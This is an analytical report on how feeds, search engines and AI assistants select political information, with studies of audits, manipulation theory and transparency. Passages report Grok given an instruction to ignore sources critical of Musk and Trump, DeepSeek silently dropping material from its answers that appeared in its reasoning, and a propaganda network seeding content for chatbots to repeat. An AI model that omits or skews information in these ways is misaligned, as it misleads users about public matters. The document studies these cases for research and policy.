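| Account, all aged 18 | Left-wing posts | Right-wing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Man with right-wing interests | 9 | 64 |
| Man with left-wing interests | 9 | 15 |
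| Woman with left-wing interests | 19 | 3 |

Because the categories are so broad, the state's voting results are a useful baseline. At the previous state election, in 2021, the CDU, AfD and FDP together won about 64% of the vote, and the three parties that Global Witness counted as left won about 25%. That is a right-to-left ratio of 2.5 to 1, higher than the 1.7 to 1 in the feed of the young man with left-wing interests. A feed that reflected the electorate would have shown most accounts more right-wing posts than they received. The 64 posts shown to the other young man are well beyond that ratio, but he had signalled right-wing interests.

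The test also had no untrained account for comparison, so it can't separate what TikTok shows by default from what TikTok shows because of the training. TikTok objected that eight automated accounts could not represent its users and that the search had already signalled an interest in politics. Global Witness replied that the only text entered was the name of the state.

Real users saw much less campaigning than the test accounts were shown. Weizenbaum-Institut's *Der Siegmund-Faktor* (2026) presents first results from 340 people in Saxony-Anhalt and Berlin who donated their TikTok data. In the two weeks before the vote, 1,388 of the 572,506 videos they viewed came from party-political accounts. That is 0.2%, or about four videos per person, and half of the donors saw none. Siegmund's account received 53% of the views that went to AfD accounts. The donors are not a representative sample,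 and they saw more political material than this, because the count leaves out posts by supporters, journalists and influencers. Still, anyone relying on the test accounts alone would greatly overestimate how much politics TikTok shows ordinary people. For the account that was shown 64 right-wing posts, 73 of roughly 350 posts were political, or about one in five.

Researchers have found an AfD advantage on TikTok often enough that it is unlikely to be an accident of one test. DW reports that researchers in Potsdam ran 30 fictitious profiles of young users before three state elections in 2024 and found that AfD-related content reached a much larger audience than other parties' content. *AfD ist Partei mit größter Sichtbarkeit auf TikTok* (Baack, 2026) reports that the University of Potsdam again found Siegmund far ahead of every other political account in 2026.

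The cause is less clear. The AfD may have faced little competition on TikTok. University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* notes that the Greens were almost absent from TikTok during the 2025 federal campaign and concentrated on Instagram. Ranking probably contributes as well. In an earlier Global Witness test described by Nieman Lab, only 8% of the party-political posts on TikTok came from accounts the testers followed, compared with 96% on Instagram, so TikTok's ranking could affect what they saw far more than Instagram's could. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, suggests that ranking may also matter more now that technology companies have stopped carrying political advertising. None of these studies measured whether a video changed anyone's vote.

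### Public AI answers before Iceland's referendum

Iceland scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but independent information service at the University of Iceland, planned to answer citizens' questions with AI. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system before its launch. A Google Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive of expert articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers and flagged sources they considered unfit.

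| | Expert archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that judged the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Reasons for the flags | All outdated | 87 untrustworthy, 23 irrelevant |

The archive dates from 2011 to 2013, so it had little on the current debate, and the model's answers usually included a note when it lacked relevant material. Web search nearly always found something, often from partisan outlets or opinion pieces. None of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Of the citations that Einarsson and colleagues could match to a survey of Icelandic audiences, 57% were to outlets with right-leaning readers. The division between nationalists and internationalists mattered more for this vote, and on that division the average source matched the population.

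Readers could not have detected the weak sources from the prose, because answers with flagged sources read about as well as the others. The developers also had little control over which sources the model cited. Listing trusted sites in the model's instructions raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%.

Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers, so a system that omits one major broadcaster misses a large part of the country's reporting. The test shows only what citizens might have received. An AI model wrote the questions, and the reviewers could see which answers came from the web, which may have influenced their judgements.

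### Google Shopping

The best-documented case of a search engine demoting results involves Google's price-comparison service, which lets people compare what different shops charge. In June 2017, the European Commission found that Google had placed this service at or near the top of its search results and demoted rival services with ranking algorithms that it did not apply to its own. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page. The practice began in Germany and Britain in 2008 and had spread to 13 European countries by the end of 2013.

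The Commission's evidence included about 1.7 billion search queries, far more than any outside researcher could collect. The ten results on the first page generally received about 95% of clicks, and the top result on the second page received about 1%. After particular demotions, traffic to some rivals suddenly fell by 85% in Britain, by up to 92% in Germany and by 80% in France. Traffic to Google's own service grew 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany.

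Shoppers had little chance of noticing, but a rival could see its visitors disappear. The British comparison site Foundem complained to the Commission in 2009. The Commission opened its investigation in 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. It won in the EU's highest court in September 2024, nearly 14 years after the investigation began, and by then many comparison sites had opened and closed.

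This case establishes more than any of the political ones. The owner ranked results in its own favour, users could not see the demotion, and people in 13 countries changed their behaviour as a result. But clicking on a different comparison site is a much smaller change than voting for a different party, and search traffic responds almost automatically to position. The Commission did not have to prove how much more shoppers paid, so that cost remains uncertain.

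### Google's test of removing news

For about two and a half months from November 2024, Google removed results from EU news publishers for 1% of its users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. The test covered its search engine, Google News and Discover. Google wanted to know how much news was worth to its business, since European law entitles publishers to payment for some uses of their work. Nearly 200 million people live in those countries, so the test probably affected well over a million.

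Google reported in March 2025 that its advertising revenue had not changed and that use of its services had fallen by 0.8%. Publishers disputed what this implied about the value of their work. Competition protects people from a bad filter only if they leave when it withholds something they want, and hardly anyone left. Users may have found the news elsewhere, not missed it, or not realised that it had gone. Google measured visits and revenue, so its results don't show which of these explanations is right.

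## When selection is manipulation, and who or what directs it

Few people would call Google's test of removing news manipulative, because it wasn't an attempt to change what people believed or how they voted. Zittrain's selective reminder withholds far less, yet it seems a clear case of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes selection manipulative.

### Three accounts of manipulation

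*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to work out what was affecting her. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes options. A manipulator may lie, or may frame accurate information to suggest a conclusion.

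In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk objects that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to make her angry, and who believes that the ranking favours posts that do. Reading her feed still makes her resent the left. The radicals hide nothing from her, yet they seem to have manipulated her. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, the same act stops being manipulation as soon as an alert victim notices it. Susser and colleagues accept this, and would call such a case a failed attempt at manipulation.

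Other definitions of manipulation are based on exploiting a weakness rather than on secrecy. Joel Rudinow gave an early one in 1978, defining manipulation as trying to influence someone's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Marianne's case fits, since the radicals play on her temper. But *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) describes a manager who tells an employee outright that her career will suffer if she refuses his improper wishes. He exploits her vulnerability, but this looks like a threat rather than manipulation. The definition must also distinguish a weakness from a sensible habit, such as trusting a search engine to put good results first.

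Klenk's own account concerns the manipulator's choice of method. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if

1. he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it.

A politician who picks a photograph of foreign-looking people because it will stir up hatred meets both conditions, whether or not voters realize what he is doing. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) extends the idea to systems that have a function but no intentions. YouTube's "watch next" feature counts as manipulative because it picks videos to keep people watching, not to show them reasons. By the same logic, a company's disclosures about its algorithm can be manipulative if the company picks them only for their effect.

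Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, replies that people can manipulate with regret. Someone who wishes honest reasons would work, but decides they won't and plays on fear instead, isn't indifferent to reasons. Klenk's later wording covers this case, because it depends only on whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of method, and here it doesn't. But it also covers a politician who gives voters excellent arguments only because such arguments win votes. Klenk is inclined to say that she manipulates them. Christiano thinks she is manipulative but may not be manipulating anybody, which seems closer to how most people use the word.

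### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The main ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
- its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
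- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A related clause covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

None of the three philosophical accounts requires harm, but the Act's ban does. The Act's preamble mentions health and financial interests in particular, so it is unclear whether changing the result of a referendum would count. It is also unclear how far the ban depends on intention. "Objective or effect" means that a regulator need not prove that a company wanted the distortion, but the word "purposefully" makes the ban hard to apply to a feed that merely maximises engagement. Elsewhere the Act classes systems *intended* to influence elections as high-risk, which places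 duties on their makers but does not ban the systems.

### Citizens with little time

Christiano's main concern is political equality, the principle that citizens should have equal shares of power over their society. Most people have jobs, families and little time for politics. It is rational for them to stop gathering information when finding more would take more effort than it is worth, so they depend heavily on what they pick up anyway at school, at work and from friends.

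He illustrates the result with two groups. Employers and professionals have to follow law and politics to do their jobs, and they talk mostly to one another. Employees in simple jobs, with no union and no say in running the firm, learn little about politics at work, and neither do most people they know. They have had less practice at telling a good argument from a half-truth that confirms what they already think, though they are no less intelligent. Targeted political messages are expensive, so the people who pay for them tend to be well off, and their interests differ from those of these employees over issues such as redistribution. The first group therefore has the means and a motive to manipulate the second.

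Epstein and Robertson's search experiments give the argument some support, since biased rankings had about twice the effect on people who knew little about the candidates. But little of the argument depends on algorithms. A newspaper owner in 1876 had the same money and motive, and readers who were just as busy. Christiano largely concedes this. He doubts that opacity or surveillance sets algorithmic messages apart from ordinary campaigning, and thinks the real differences are the amount of data, the precision and the speed. Two of his main remedies, stronger unions and more democratic workplaces, would help against any kind of propaganda.

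Filters could also narrow the gap. In ten minutes, someone can probably learn more about a local ballot from an AI assistant than from any other source. Whether this makes citizens more equal depends on who uses assistants and how good the answers are. Christiano calls his own argument "extremely speculative".

### Manipulating a community but none of its members

Suppose Facebook sent Zittrain's selective reminder to vote. The people who received it would have a good reason to vote, and everyone else would be as free to vote as before. Facebook would have chosen the winner, even though it is hard to name anyone whose judgement it bypassed.

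Pham, Rubel and Castro argue in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy* that a group can be manipulated even when no particular member is. They adapt Klenk's two conditions to groups, and call the manipulation "emergent" when it doesn't reduce to the manipulation of individuals and doesn't depend on which individuals respond.

Pham and colleagues' main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where one large party drew mostly Indo-Caribbean voters and the other mostly Afro-Caribbean ones. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, working for the first party, took up a protest movement called "Do So!" and promoted it to young people of every background as a cool way to reject politics by not voting. Its former chief executive, Alexander Nix, explained in a recorded sales presentation that young Afro-Caribbeans would stay at home, while young Indo-Caribbeans would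 vote anyway because their parents told them to. Both groups received the same message, which favored neither party, but this difference in turnout would help Cambridge Analytica's client. Nix said the campaign swung the election by about 6%, but he was selling a service and had a reputation for exaggerating. Pham and colleagues consider the effect unclear.

A sceptic could answer that the campaign still had to influence somebody. Anyone who stayed at home because of "Do So!" was responding to a movement whose sponsor had concealed itself, so she was a victim of hidden influence, if only slightly. Now suppose a filter shows an accurate report on the cost of a flood barrier only to wavering supporters, and an accurate report on flood risk only to people who are already convinced. The waverers are victims in the same way, because the filter has given them a one-sided picture.

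This answer doesn't work for the reminder, which leaves nobody with a distorted picture. It also doesn't work for another of Pham and colleagues' examples, in which the well-informed members of an assembly all support some public good, such as a new school. Vague rumours about free-riders lead each member to doubt that the others will contribute, so they reject what they all wanted, even though each has reasoned sensibly.

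The reminder could be called unfair rather than manipulative, like gerrymandering, which doesn't deceive voters either. The choice of word matters in practice because a regulator applying Article 5 has to find people whose ability to make an informed decision has suffered, and there might not be any after a selective reminder.

### Owners and states

A filter's owner can direct it most easily. In 2023, Twitter reportedly used a hidden multiplier to boost posts by its owner, Elon Musk. The motive seems to have been attention rather than votes, but Musk often posts about politics, so boosting all his posts also boosted his political opinions.

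In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its standing instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer there, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. If so, Musk did not direct the change, but it is still worrying that one employee could alter what Grok told all its users. Users caught the change because xAI did not keep Grok's instructions secret.

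States can direct a filter through the companies they regulate. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) measured a possible effect of such rules in *Information suppression in large language models*. They compared DeepSeek's answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts with the reasoning text it generated first. Material about government accountability, transparency and civic mobilisation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

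Answers are usually shorter than the reasoning behind them, so they normally leave some of it out. But DeepSeek's reasoning included the material missing from its answers, so the omissions can't be explained by DeepSeek never having read about these subjects. Comparing the reasoning with the answers can't show whether an official asked for the omissions or the company guessed what officials would want.

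### Outsiders who write for machines

People who don't control a filter can still influence what it shows by supplying material for it to select from. A pro-Russian network of about 150 websites, known as Pravda, published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, largely copied from Russian state media and similar sources. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspect that the articles are meant to be picked up by search engines and language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

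A later audit by Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates than NewsGuard did. Four chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, mostly on narrow questions that reputable sites had not covered. NewsGuard had asked specifically about falsehoods the network was spreading, which probably explains much of the difference. The network mainly spreads lies, so it is only partly an example of selection.

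A party can also gain exposure honestly. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) measured how much it could gain by rewriting a single web page. They used questions about the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 election to Japan's lower house, such as which party to vote for if you want more defence spending. For each question, they collected web pages that search engines or AI assistants had used at the time, and had three language models answer from those pages. Then they had a model rewrite one page to raise a named party's exposure, put it back among the others and repeated the question.

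Rewriting worked best when it organised the page more clearly or stressed what set the party apart from its rivals. Both kinds of rewriting came with instructions to preserve the facts. Clearer organisation raised the share of answers mentioning the party by 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding quotations and statistics was generally less effective.

Small parties had the most to gain in relative terms. Japan's least popular parties got more words than any rival in only 2.3% of answers, and better-structured pages raised that share by 1.2 percentage points. Rewriting a page without naming a party to promote rarely helped any party, partly because most pages discuss several. In the American data, 92% of pages mentioned both major parties.

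These gains are small, and because Zhang and Xiao switched off live search, they assume that the page has already reached the model. The study counted every mention of a party, favorable or not, and did not test whether anyone's opinion changed. Telling a model which party the user supported could matter far more than any single rewrite. With one model, the Democrats' share of the words about parties was 11.6 points higher when the user was a Democrat than when the user was a Republican. But rewriting is easy for a party, which can edit its own site whenever it likes. In the Japanese data, parties' own sites and other self-published pages made up between 25% and 44% of the assistants' citations.

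### Direction without a director

A training objective can give a filter a direction that nobody chose. Facebook's former president Sean Parker said the question guiding its design was how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". Although that aim is commercial rather than political, ranking by engagement had political side effects on both Twitter and Facebook, such as the extra exposure Twitter gave to hostile posts.

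The three accounts of manipulation give different verdicts on these cases:

| Case | Hidden influence | Exploiting a weakness | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter multiplies its owner's scores | Yes, if the aim was to influence readers | Doubtful: reading what is on top is more a habit than a weakness | Yes |
| An employee tells Grok to ignore certain sources | Doubtful: users could find the instruction | Yes: people rarely allow for missing sources | No, if the employee sincerely thought the sources were wrong |
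| DeepSeek refuses a question | No: the user sees the refusal | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek silently drops a point | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A party rewrites an accurate page for AI systems | Yes: readers can't see the tailoring | Doubtful: the weakness is in the model, not the reader | Only if the party doesn't care whether the page informs people |
| A feed ranks by engagement, with no political aim | No: nobody intends to steer political decisions | Only if the designers know that they are playing on a weakness | Yes, in Klenk's later version |

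The accounts agree only on the silent omission, and disagree most about the engagement-ranked feed, which is by far the most common case. Susser and colleagues could reply that the feed's owner covertly influences a different decision, how long to keep scrolling. Klenk's account counts the feed as manipulative, but it is perhaps too broad, since it would also count a feed of cooking videos ranked by watch time. He acknowledges that the account still has to avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

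### Whether intent matters

Two feeds could each reduce the same party's vote by 10,000 for different reasons. An engineer might have designed one to make the party lose, while the other might have promoted angry posts about the party only because they drew more replies.

The main reason to think intent doesn't matter is that the party and its voters have lost the same amount in both cases. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* points out that some influence seems manipulative to people even though nobody had bad intentions. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* goes further, arguing that the algorithm itself is the manipulator and that companies should take precautions before releasing it, whatever their engineers intended. Requiring intent would also reward a company for never checking how its ranking affects politics.

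Intent does affect what happens next, though. An engineer who wants a party to lose will concentrate on close races, hide what he did and try again if somebody removes his code. Nobody directs an accidental skew this way, and it may even reverse when users' tastes change. So two feeds that did equal damage in one election, one skewed deliberately and the other by accident, are not equally dangerous in the next. Intent also matters for blame. Newspapers have always printed scandals because scandals sell. If every political side effect of that counts as manipulation, the word no longer distinguishes people who set out to steer others.

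Both arguments are sound, but they answer different questions. The size of the effect is enough to decide whether a feed needs correcting, while accusing someone of rigging an election requires evidence of intent. Many cases probably fall between intended and unintended, because companies constantly run experiments and may discover a skew they never planned. Christiano's definition of manipulation covers influence that exploits flaws in people's reasoning if whoever started it intends the damage to their judgement or "at least" welcomes it. By that standard, a company starts manipulating its users when it learns that its ranking favours one party by provoking them and keeps the ranking because it likes the result, even though the ranking itself hasn't changed.

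## Opacity: what stays hidden and what outsiders can measure

A ranking can be opaque to some people and not to others. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defined a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if she does not then know everything about it that matters. In the town hall example, the hidden multiplier is opaque to the resident, partly opaque to the woman who wrote the angry post, and not opaque to the engineer who typed it in.

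### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three things people may mean when they call an algorithm a black box, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) explains. A company may deliberately conceal how its system works. Or the system may be open to inspection, but only people with technical training can understand it. X has documented its "For You" feed, for example, but few of its users could follow the documentation. Finally, a system may work so differently from human reasoning that nobody, not even its builders, can fully explain its outputs.

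The company keeps the multiplier secret but could disclose it in one sentence. Müller calls this "shallow" opacity, because whoever runs the system could give the reasons. The company couldn't explain in a sentence why the feed's model gives the resident a 3% chance of replying to the angry post, because that figure comes from a huge number of learned connections. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that an expert who could understand such a model in principle may be unable to review it in practice, because it has too many parts. Even someone who can inspect the whole model can't always be sure that it doesn't follow a hidden rule.

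Müller adds a "deep" opacity of data, meaning that nobody can list everything a set of records might reveal, because someone may later analyse it with a new method or combine it with other records. Zittrain's selective reminder exploits a similar opacity, since users who "liked" a few pages may not have realised that Facebook could predict their votes from those likes.

### Separate feeds that keep changing

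Two other obstacles matter more to a community than to any one user: personalisation and constant change.

When everyone gets the same list, a single observer can study it. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) describes an 11-month study of r/popular, a feed of trending posts on the discussion site Reddit. Anyone can view it, so the researchers didn't need to imitate different users. A personalised feed, by contrast, depends on what each user has done before. As Morosini, Cen and colleagues explain in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), recommendations also influence what users do next, which influences later recommendations. There are far too many possible user histories to test them all.

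Two neighbours who compare phones and see different posts about the town hall can't conclude from this that the system treats them differently in any systematic way, because feeds can differ even between accounts that behave identically. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two new accounts that behaved identically and found that the hashtags in their feeds were only 10% similar on average. An earlier study had found 35%.

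Because these systems change constantly, findings about them stay true for only a limited time. Wood and Rebera note that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. Earlier tests of TikTok had found that following an account influenced its recommendations the most. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated those tests more than three years later, in early 2025, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. They could not tell how much of the difference came from the algorithm, because the videos on TikTok and some details of the tests had also changed. Repeating the work took about nine person-months, partly because one earlier team's code was no longer available and another's was incomplete.

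### How much has to stay hidden

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people often overstate the importance of technical opacity. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has her own interests and can hide what she does. The paper treats organisations that use algorithms to make important decisions as agents of the public. Secrecy can help such an organisation conceal bias or careless work.

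They doubt that complexity prevents useful disclosure, because the developer chose the complex model and a more understandable one often performs nearly as well. Even when nobody can explain a model, its owner can disclose its objective, training data and test results. In the town hall example, the company could reveal that a reply counts as much as ten likes without explaining any individual prediction.

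Companies also object that people would game a system they understood. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a disclosure leads to serious gaming only under four conditions:

- the system relies on a loose stand-in for what it ought to measure
- people can change the characteristic that the disclosure concerns
- changing it costs them little
- the change improves their result without making them more deserving

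These conditions often don't hold in the cases Cofone and Strandburg mainly discuss, such as loans and jobs, because applicants can't change their age or easily change their finances. But they hold fairly well for a feed. Predicted replies are a rough measure of a post's value to readers, and anyone can quickly make a post angrier without making it better. Publishing the exact weights could do some harm, although people who post already learn what ranks well by watching what spreads.

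The other common objection is trade secrecy. Rivals can usually buy an ordinary product and take it apart, which limits how long its maker's secret lasts. Cofone and Strandburg point out that often only the company can see all of an algorithm's decisions, because they go to many separate people. Rivals then have little to study, so the secret can last much longer than the cost of developing the system would justify. The same is true of a personalised feed.

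Cofone and Strandburg would first disclose a system's error rates and how its decisions differ across groups, because nobody can use that information to game the system. Error rates suit loans, because borrowers either repay or don't, but they are harder to apply to feeds, because people disagree about what the correct feed would be. Results by group are easier to apply. A platform could publish how much it amplifies each party's posts without revealing any code, so the case for hiding a feed's results is much weaker than the case for hiding its formula.

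### Four ways to measure a filter from outside

Outsiders who lack such figures have to collect their own.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated accounts | How a filter responds when one feature of an account changes | What real people see |
| Browser extensions | What volunteers see on a computer, and how they react when researchers alter it | What appears in phone apps |
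| Donated data | What volunteers saw in the past, including on phones | What the filter passed over, or what caused a pattern |
| Experiments without the platform's help | How real users respond to changes that outsiders can make | The effect of changes that only the company can make |

#### Simulated accounts

Simulated accounts give researchers the most control. A real 25-year-old and a real 55-year-old behave differently, so comparing their feeds can't show whether a platform responds to age itself. To separate age from behaviour, Morosini and colleagues wrote 14 fictional personas with different political views and backgrounds, and created 80 accounts on X for each. They used GPT-4o to choose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona's 80 accounts followed the same instructions, but some had a different birth date, a name that suggested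 another gender, or an internet address in another place.

The accounts ran for 24 days from election day in November 2024 and recorded over 200,000 post views. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts. Changing the age, gender or location made little difference on average, but it seemed to shift some personas' feeds in opposite directions. About twice as many of these effects were statistically significant as chance alone would produce, so perhaps half of the significant ones are false positives, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

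The main weakness of simulated users is that they may be unrealistic. Morosini and colleagues told the language model to act on at least one post in five, and a model instructed to behave like a committed conservative may not behave like a real one. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, adds that platforms may treat new accounts differently from long-established ones. Its simulated users had one interest each, and the cost of running them limited the study to four topics, one location and ten days.

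Simulated accounts suit some questions better than real users' accounts because, as Efstratiou and colleagues note, they can show an algorithm's starting tendencies without a user's own activity obscuring them. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers copied TikTok accounts after the same initial run, which let them use different feed controls on accounts with a shared history.

A test can also fail without the researchers noticing. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the tests and 15 more afterwards. When the researchers requested TikTok's records of the accounts, the viewing history was almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok's algorithm may never have received the test accounts' missing likes and follows, so the finding that watching mattered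 more than liking or following may be partly an artefact.

An auditor could honestly report either a huge or a moderate effect of location from the same data, depending on the measure of similarity. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, the American accounts in Mosnar and colleagues' study resembled one another about ten times as much as they resembled most of the accounts in other countries. On a more lenient measure, the similarity was 80% to 90% among American accounts and about 65% across countries.

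#### Browser extensions and donated data

To find out what real people see, researchers need volunteers, who can install a browser extension that records their feeds. *Rally and WebScience* (2022) describes tools for such research and a pilot study of political and Covid news that enrolled 2,709 people in four months. The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* reports that its extension has collected data from about 10,000 people since November 2022, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 are currently active.

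Browser extensions can also change what volunteers see, as in the experiments that moved hostile posts up or down on X. But they work only with what the platform sends to the browser, and they may stop working when the platform redesigns its site. *Imagining, Studying and Realising A Less Harmful App Ecosystem* (2022) explains that phones have no equivalent of extensions for apps.

Donated data can include activity on phones. Volunteers ask a company for its records of their activity and pass them on to researchers, but few people do so, even for money. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) reports that researchers invited 1,590 TikTok users to donate and offered up to $16 each. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never returned, so at most 14% of those invited donated. In *Assessing mobile instant messenger networks with donated data*, 19% of 4,800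 survey panel members were willing to share WhatsApp data, and 10% did.

Low participation distorts the results only if donors differ from other people in ways related to what is being measured. *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* cites a study in which people who were politically interested, left-leaning or heavy users of social media were more likely to donate. Another study, of Facebook users, found no difference in how often donors and non-donors said they used the site. If left-leaning people do donate more, a feed that matches its users' tastes will look further left in the donated data than it is for the public. Researchers can correct for political views if they ask about them, but they can't correct for traits they didn't measure.

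Neither kind of record reveals withholding by itself, so a researcher still needs a baseline, such as the same person's chronological feed.

#### Experiments without the platform's help

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) identifies three obstacles for researchers: they can't change the system, can't observe it fully, and don't know how it works. Experiments that outsiders run themselves mainly address the first. Outsiders can use features that are open to everyone, as the experiment on X did by paying users to choose one of the platform's two feeds. They could also test warning labels by publishing similar posts with and without them and counting the replies. But they would not control who saw the posts, and the people who replied might not know they were in a study.

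Newer platforms let outsiders do much more. Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, lets them build parts of the service, including feeds and moderation tools. Researchers can write two ranking algorithms, offer them to real users and compare them without any company's permission. They know how both algorithms work because they wrote them.

Such an experiment shows how people respond to the researchers' rankings, which may be quite different from TikTok's. Bluesky's users may also differ from TikTok's. People in different groups can reply to one another, which makes the groups harder to compare. Condom-Tibau and colleagues rated the established kinds of social media experiment on nine qualities, including realism, control and ease of repetition. They judged that every highly realistic kind had serious weaknesses elsewhere. Experiments run by the platforms scored well on realism,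 control and scale, but outsiders can take part only if the company agrees.

### How many posts an audit needs

Even a well-designed audit can miss a bias because it is too small. Suppose one party's posts make up 30% of political posts in a chronological feed, and an auditor wants to know whether their share is higher in the algorithmic feed. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none (5% significance). A standard approximation gives the number of posts she needs from each feed:

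n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here d is the difference she wants to detect and p is the midpoint between the two shares.

A rise from 30% to 32%: 16 × 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 8,600 posts

A rise from 30% to 40%: 16 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 360 posts

The difference is squared, so a bias one-fifth the size takes about 24 times as many posts to find.

The formula assumes that the posts are independent, but posts in one person's feed tend to resemble each other. If the auditor collects 100 posts from each user, and the correlation between posts in the same feed is 0.05, she has to multiply the total by

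1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95

For the two-point rise, she then needs about 51,000 posts per group, or 510 users.

| Rise in the party's share | Independent posts per group | Users per group, with 100 posts each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 31% | 33,900 | 2,020 |
| 30% to 32% | 8,600 | 510 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,400 | 84 |
| 30% to 40% | 360 | 22 |

Collecting more posts from the same people hardly helps. With 1,000 posts per user instead of 100, the auditor would still need about 440 users per group to detect the two-point rise. To detect a one-point rise with 100 posts each, she would need about 4,000 volunteers in total, which is more than the National Internet Observatory's active panel.

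She needs fewer users if she compares two feeds for the same user, as Morosini and colleagues did, because differences between users then largely cancel out. But to get a separate answer for each party's supporters, she needs enough users from each party. A bias confined to one town may be impossible to detect this way, since the town might not have 1,000 residents willing to install an extension.

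Small biases are therefore the hardest to find, even though they can decide close votes. But the company that runs the feed has plenty of data, and with a million users in each group, it could detect a difference of about 0.05 points under the same assumptions. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms routinely run large experiments and typically don't disclose them.

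## Transparency as a remedy and its limits

A company that runs a feed can detect political biases too small for any outside audit to find, so an obvious remedy is to make it disclose them. The case for transparency is an argument in three steps:

1. Disclosure makes a filter's selection visible.
2. People or institutions who can see the selection can correct for it.
3. Once they have corrected for it, the selection no longer influences what the community decides.

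Transparency is appealing partly because it doesn't require people to agree on what a fair feed would look like. The company keeps selecting content as before, and everyone else adjusts. Whether they can adjust depends on what the company discloses and to whom. It might warn its users, explain individual results to them, publish its code, or let researchers and regulators inspect its systems.

Transparency would remove most of the advantage gained in Zittrain's example, in which Facebook reminds only some users to vote. If Facebook had to tell everyone it left out that it was urging other people to vote that day, the notice would itself remind them to vote. Few omissions are this easy to repair, because a notice that something was left out rarely supplies what was missing.

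### Warning users

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a language model set up to change their minds. The first experiment was about housing, and the second covered fifteen topics, such as the death penalty. Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that a language model may be under instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning plus a sentence stating which side the model would argue for.

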